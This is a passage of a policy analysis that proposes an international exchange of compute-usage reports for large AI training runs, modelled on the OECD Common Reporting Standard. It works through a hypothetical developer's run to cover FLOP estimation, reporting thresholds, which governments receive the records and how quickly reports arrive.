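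For most of the largest training runs, a duty on compute providers would produce a report from the developer or from someone who profits from its success. The rich man in the Isle of Man whose own company reports his account is in the same position. His arrangement arose through a loophole in the CRS, but in AI it is the normal case. Smaller developers that rent ordinary cloud capacity would be easier to monitor than Google.

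Evasion rates for the self-employed cannot predict how often AI companies would lie. A plumber can hide cash income without anyone's help. A three-month training run on 60 000 chips involves many engineers, any of whom could go to a regulator or a newspaper. It also leaves large electricity bills and detailed logs, and the company usually wants to sell the result. Concealment is more plausible when a developer keeps a model for its own use, or when a run is close to the threshold. In such cases only a few people may know exactly how much computing the run used, and an error in the company's favour would be hard to prove.

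Governments could also collect reports from a third party earlier in the supply chain, the chip maker. It has no reason to hide how many chips it sold to Meta, and the sale appears in its own accounts. On Heim and colleagues' assumptions, 100 000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 54 days. Like the cluster reports under Order 14110, a sales report would show which companies could train at that scale. The crypto framework similarly requires platforms to report transfers to private wallets, and in both cases the report records an asset as it leaves outsiders' view.

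Google's chips would be an exception, because Google designs them rather than buying them finished from a company like Nvidia. Broadcom, which helps develop them, and TSMC, which makes them, could report the quantities instead. This has a precedent, since chip factories already send BIS quarterly reports about some of their customers. Chips sold before the rule took effect would be missing from the reports, so regulators would also need an initial count at each data centre.

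Governments could follow the real-estate agreement and exchange what developers have already told them, such as the notifications that the European Commission receives, without creating any new duty to report. This would be weaker than a full reporting system, but it would be cheaper and might begin years earlier. The figures would come from the developers themselves, though a second government could compare them with chip sales or electricity use in its own territory.

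Any reporting rule would also give developers a reason to shift work outside its definitions, just as owners of hidden money shifted funds into property. If the rule counted only the main training run, a developer could shift work from that run to the later stages that refine the model. A definition covering all the computing used to build a model would be harder to avoid, but the company would have to decide which experiments and failed attempts to count, and an outsider would have trouble checking that decision.

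The largest training runs grow so quickly that governments would have to close such gaps much faster than they did in tax. The 2023 amendments to the Common Reporting Standard will take four years to reach the first exchanges.

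## A training-run exchange built on the same pattern

Governments have already reused the CRS design several times. The OECD publishes separate multilateral agreements, each with its own file format, for bank accounts, crypto-assets, sales through online platforms, multinational groups' tax reports and the global minimum tax. The crypto-asset agreement, like the CRS, commits tax authorities to exchange data automatically every year. Governments could write a similar agreement for training runs, though they would need a new treaty because the existing convention covers only tax.

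In a hypothetical case, Halvorsen AI, a developer headquartered in Norway, rents 25 000 chips from a provider in Ireland from 1 February to 28 May 2026 and uses all of them to train one model. The provider reports the rental to an Irish regulator, which sends a record abroad.

### A record of computing used

Most CRS fields have a counterpart in computing. The first column below follows the amended standard as it appears in the Government of Mauritius' *Income Tax (Common Reporting Standard) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). Because a training-run report is more sensitive than a bank balance, the Irish regulator would keep the full record and send a shorter copy abroad.

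| CRS field | Compute equivalent | Entry for Halvorsen | In the copy sent abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Customer | Halvorsen AI | Yes |
| Controlling person and role | Ultimate parent company | None | Yes |
| Country of tax residence | Country where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Norway | Yes |
| Tax identification number | Worldwide company code | Halvorsen's code | Yes |
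| Reporting institution | Compute provider | The Irish company | Country only |
| Account number | Contract number | The provider's own number | Replaced by a reference number |
| Balance at the end of the year | FLOP used during the period | 10^26 | Rounded |
| Interest and other payments | Chip-hours billed | 69 million | No |
| Currency | Type of chip | The model rented | No |
| Whether the holder has given a valid self-certification | Whether the customer has stated its purpose, and what it is | Yes, training | Yes |
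| Number of joint holders | Number of companies sharing the contract | One | Yes |

The provider has to report total computing use for the period, much as crypto-asset platforms report the year's transactions, because a year-end figure could miss a training run entirely. Marta Reis usually still has her savings in January, but Halvorsen stops using its rented chips in May, so its usage on 31 December would be zero.

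Companies have no worldwide tax number, but many have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to help them recognise the same company in reports from different banks. The public register of these codes also lists the parent companies of many holders. Governments could require the code from anyone who rents computing on this scale, and the cost would be trivial for a company that spends millions on chips.

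Resellers could cause double counting, as joint accounts did in Denmark. If Halvorsen rented through a reseller, the Irish provider would report the reseller as its customer, and the reseller would report Halvorsen for the same hours. The record should mark capacity that a customer resells, so that the receiving authority counts it only once. When a developer owns its data centre, the record should name the same company as both customer and provider.

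### Turning chip-hours into FLOP

To calculate FLOP, the exchange could follow the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which use the familiar product of chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation (the share of that speed that the chips reach). Suppose that Halvorsen's chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and reach 40% of it:

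25 000 × 10^7 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 10^26 FLOP

Ten million seconds is about 116 days, or 1 February to 28 May. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the customer uses several types of chip, the provider uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

The provider can get the number of chips and the rental time from its bills, and the peak speed from the chip maker's specifications, but the bills don't show utilisation. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% in their estimate for the American threshold, while the Commission uses 50% in its worked examples. Halvorsen's run would come to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the lower rate and 1.25 × 10^26 at the higher one. Irish officials could therefore put the same rental on either side of a 10^26 threshold, depending on which rate they assumed.

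The multilateral agreement (MCAA), which the Russian legal database Garant reproduces, allows similar differences in how countries classify payments. But if each country chose its own utilisation rate, nobody could reliably add their figures together.

Peak speed also depends on the length of the numbers the customer computes with. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length, but a bill doesn't show which length the customer chose.

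The agreement could deal with both problems by fixing one speed for each type of chip and one utilisation rate for everybody. Officials could update these values without a new treaty. The figure for any particular run would be approximate, but Ireland and Japan would calculate the same figure for the same rental.

Some providers could also supply measurements. Heim and colleagues list several, including counters inside the chips, data moving to and from their memory, and electricity use, though it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

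Developers can use a second method that doesn't depend on the hardware. A language model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training sets) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve it. For some models of a common design, the Commission therefore accepts this approximation:

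total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 FLOP. Norway's regulator could ask Halvorsen for its parameter and token counts and compare the compute they imply with the Irish record. Halvorsen would probably consider these counts trade secrets, so the regulator should keep them out of the exchange.

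Under the Commission's guidelines, developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a developer reports 10^26, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. The exchange should collect records of runs well below the level that concerns governments, since the data can't show exactly when a run crosses a threshold.

### What billing records cannot show

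If a company used the same 25 000 chips all year to run a finished chatbot for the public, its provider would report about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times as much as for Halvorsen's run, even though the chips did no training. A list based only on FLOP would therefore mix operators of popular services with developers of new models.

A statement of purpose, similar to the self-certification in the CRS, would help to separate them. Heim and colleagues describe a scheme in which each provider would list the sets of machines it offers that are large enough to train the most advanced models efficiently. The provider would ask any customer who wanted one of these sets to state what it was for, compare the answer with the pattern of activity on the machines, and investigate when the result was unclear. The record would include the customer's statement and any doubts the provider had about it.

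Governments that distrust each other would want better evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how states could check each other's work even when some are determined to cheat. They think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by measures such as power consumption. They suggest instead that data centres keep a register of what their chips have done, and that inspectors repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Few such computers exist, and they call the requirement "a tall order". An exchange could still require data centres to keep the register, so that a government that doubted a record could ask for something specific.

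Even an honest provider would have trouble deciding which work counts as training. The European Commission wants developers to count all the computing that contributes to a model's abilities. Suppose Halvorsen uses an older model to write 100 practice texts and trains the new one on the best ten. If the texts are not public, Halvorsen must count the computing used to write all 100, but to the provider that work would look like an ordinary chatbot service.

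Developers need not count safety tests, failed experiments whose results they discard, or the training of a larger model whose answers they use to teach a smaller one. A provider would bill for all of these if they ran on its machines.

The provider's total can also be too low. If Halvorsen had started from a model already trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rules would require Halvorsen to include that amount, but the Irish company would know only about the work on its own machines.

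The exchange should record "computing used" and leave the regulator, who can question the developer, to decide what legally counts as training. Banks similarly report interest and leave the tax office to work out the tax.

### Adding up purchases from three providers

Suppose Halvorsen instead buys a third of its computing from each of three providers, in Ireland, Canada and Japan. Each supplies about 8 300 chips for 116 days, or 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. What other governments learn depends on the reporting threshold and on how each provider identifies the customer.

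| Reporting threshold | How the providers identify Halvorsen | Records | What a reader of the records would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Any way | None | Nothing |
| 10^25 FLOP | Same company code | Three | One customer with 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | Three unrelated names | Three | Three customers with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP each |

Billing records cover only one provider at a time, which Ansari considers their main limitation. Lowering the threshold for collecting records solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to recognise that the three customers are the same company.

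Under the CRS, Portugal can add up Reis's accounts in several countries because the banks report her Portuguese tax number. Company names often differ between records for ordinary reasons. Halvorsen might sign its Canadian contract through a Canadian subsidiary, and the Japanese provider might write the name in Japanese characters. The record should therefore always include the code of the ultimate parent company, even when a subsidiary is the customer.

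Tenfold bands would again leave the total unclear, but rounding to one significant figure would give 3 × 10^25 three times, or 9 × 10^25 in total. That is close enough to 10^26 for an official to ask the three countries for exact figures. Given the 30% margin of error, officials could sensibly ask whenever the total passed about 7 × 10^25. However, a thief would learn more about the developer's spending from a rounded figure than from a band.

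A threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 6.9 million hours on Halvorsen's chips, which would cost around USD 14 million at USD 2 an hour. The exchange would therefore leave out universities and most small companies. Nobody has published a count of the customers above this level, but they must far outnumber the developers of the very largest models. The records would include many chatbot services and research projects that no foreign government needs to know about.

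If providers restarted their count every quarter, they would split Halvorsen's run at the end of March. They should instead report both the quarter's use and the total for the past 12 months.

The thresholds will also need regular revision as models grow. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and to review it periodically. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold but gives no method for calculating a new one.

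Governments could put compute thresholds in a schedule to regulations, which a minister could update every year without a new act of parliament. Some countries adopt CRS amendments this way. Mauritius, for example, has the whole standard in a schedule to its tax regulations. It signed the addendum to the MCAA on 12 December 2025, and the minister made the new regulations 15 weeks later, on 27 March 2026. They applied retroactively from 1 January.

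### Which governments receive the record

Portugal gains revenue if it acts on Reis's record, but Norway would have mixed interests in regulating Halvorsen. It could order the company to test its model or fine it for breaking the law, but it would also benefit from the company's jobs, taxes and success abroad. If criminals used the model for cyberattacks, many of the victims would probably live in other countries.

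Norway is an easy case because few governments would worry about what it might do with an AI model. Another developer's home government might own the developer or want its model for the armed forces. A rule that sent the record only to the home country could then give it to the government that other members distrusted.

Home-state routing still has practical advantages. Norway would receive the Irish, Canadian and Japanese records and could add them up, and it would have the legal power to question the company. Only one foreign government would hold a copy of each record. These advantages are lost if the home country is outside the exchange.

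Sending every record to every member would remove the dependence on Norway. EU governments already share some tax data in this way. Under a 2018 directive known as DAC6, tax advisers report certain cross-border tax schemes, and the authorities enter them in a central directory that all member states can consult. But those governments belong to the same union and accept the rulings of the same court. In a compute exchange with 12 members, each record would go to offices in 11 other countries, and each copy would add to the risk of leaks and misuse.

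A multinational group's tax reports instead go to the tax authorities of the countries where it does business, according to the Mauritius Revenue Authority. The equivalent for AI would be to send reports to the countries where a developer offers its model. A cloud provider doesn't know which countries those will be, and the developer may not have decided during training. The model could also harm people in countries where nobody sells it.

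A more useful part of that system is its fallback for missing reports. A country may use a second filing route if the parent company's government doesn't require the report, has no exchange agreement in place in time, or fails to send the report in practice. Under a similar rule in a compute exchange, if Ireland failed to send its record, any member where Halvorsen did business could require the company to report directly. The EU can already require this for models on its market.

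The remaining option is for a common body to receive the records and add them up. The OECD does not do this in the existing exchanges. Tax Management India's *Article 9* shows that, under the agreement on multinational groups' reports, the OECD secretariat passes on notifications between authorities. The operator of the Common Transmission System cannot read the tax files. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a better precedent, because governments report their stocks of nuclear material to it without showing the reports to each other.

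| Route, with 12 members | Who could add up Halvorsen's three purchases | Who holds the Irish record besides Ireland | What happens if Norway takes no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state only | Norway | Norway | Nobody else learns of the run |
| All members | Every member | 11 governments | The others can question Norway or the company |
| Common body | The body | The body | The body can inform the others |

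A common body would need staff whom all the members trusted, and its database would be an obvious target for spies. But it would have only one set of computers to protect, and could pay for better security than most regulators can afford. Reducing the number of connections is not a good reason to create it, because 12 members would form only 66 pairs. The CRS had more than 5 400 active exchange relationships in March 2024, according to the OECD's *CRS information*.

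The most promising arrangement combines a common body with home-state routing. Ireland, Canada and Japan would each send their record to both Norway and the body. The body would add the three figures, ask for exact figures, and tell the other members that Halvorsen had used about 10^26 FLOP for training. It would tell them nothing about customers whose totals remained low or whose work was clearly not training. Norway would receive all the records on its own companies, including those too small to interest anyone else.

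Members would also need to report domestic customers to the body, or it would not learn about an American developer's runs in Texas. Governments with the most advanced developers would find this the hardest condition to accept. A small group of close allies could avoid the expense of a new organisation by sending each other records of all runs above 10^25 FLOP, much as EU members share reports on tax schemes.

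### When the record arrives

Under the CRS timetable, Ireland would send the data for 2026 by 30 September 2027, 16 months after Halvorsen's run ended. Exchanges of multinational groups' tax reports can be slower. Tax Management India's *Article 3* gives 18 months after the end of the group's financial year as the deadline for the first exchange, so a report on 2026 could arrive as late as June 2028.

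The CRS needs several months because banks file millions of records, which tax offices must check and sort by country. A compute regulator might have a few dozen records and could check them in days. The EU's exchange of reports on tax schemes is much faster than the CRS. Advisers have 30 days to report a scheme, and governments exchange the reports within one month of the end of each quarter.

| System | When other governments would first hear of Halvorsen's run | Stage of the run |
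|---|---|---|
| CRS timetable | 30 September 2027 | 16 months after the end |
| Reports every six months, sent one month later | 31 July 2026 | Two months after the end |
| Reports every quarter, sent one month later | 30 April 2026 | Four weeks before the end |
| Report within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP | 26 February 2026 | About a fifth complete |
| Notice before the start | January 2026 | Not yet begun |

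The quarterly system does well here partly by luck. Its first report would cover February and March and show about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If Halvorsen had started on 1 April instead, the run would have finished on 25 July, six days before the first quarterly report was due. With 100 000 chips, Halvorsen could finish the same run in 29 days, and the quarterly report would arrive after the run had ended, whatever the start date.

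A report triggered by the amount of computing used does not have this weakness. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the regulatory threshold. With all its chips in Ireland, Halvorsen would pass 10^25 FLOP on 12 February. If the provider and the regulator together had two weeks to report this, other governments would know by 26 February, three months before the run was due to end. If Halvorsen used the three providers at the same time, each would see it pass 10^25 FLOP on 7 March, and the reports would be due by 21 March.

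Governments could also require notice before a training run starts. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total computing before the main training run, because they must plan the run and reserve machines in advance. The two weeks for notification can therefore begin before training does. The provider could confirm the plan, since customers often reserve large groups of machines for weeks or months. A notice could go out when Halvorsen signed its contract in January.

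After giving advance notice, a developer might cancel a run, add chips or restart after a fault. The correction codes in the CRS format could handle these changes. Advance notice would also be the most valuable record to steal, so members might send it only to the developer's home government and the common body, and inform others once training had begun.

A late report has no value for some purposes. By September 2027 Halvorsen could have been selling its model for more than a year, so a government could no longer require safety tests before release or check how the company protected the unfinished model. The model might also be far from the most advanced by then, because the largest training runs will grow about sixfold in 16 months if they continue to double in size every six months.

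Late reports would still help governments enforce their laws. If Halvorsen sold its model in the EU without notifying the Commission, the Irish record would be a reason to investigate, even after 16 months. After a serious incident, investigators could also use old records to find out which companies had enough computing power to train the model. Officials who revise the thresholds need to know how many customers passed them in earlier years, and that information can arrive late.

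A yearly file would also let the regulator check the faster reports. Providers that file within two weeks will make mistakes, and some may leave customers out. After a provider closed its accounts each year, the regulator could compare the total hours in those reports with the hours the provider had billed. The CRS deadline of nine months would be adequate for this, as long as providers had to keep the underlying records until the comparison was complete.
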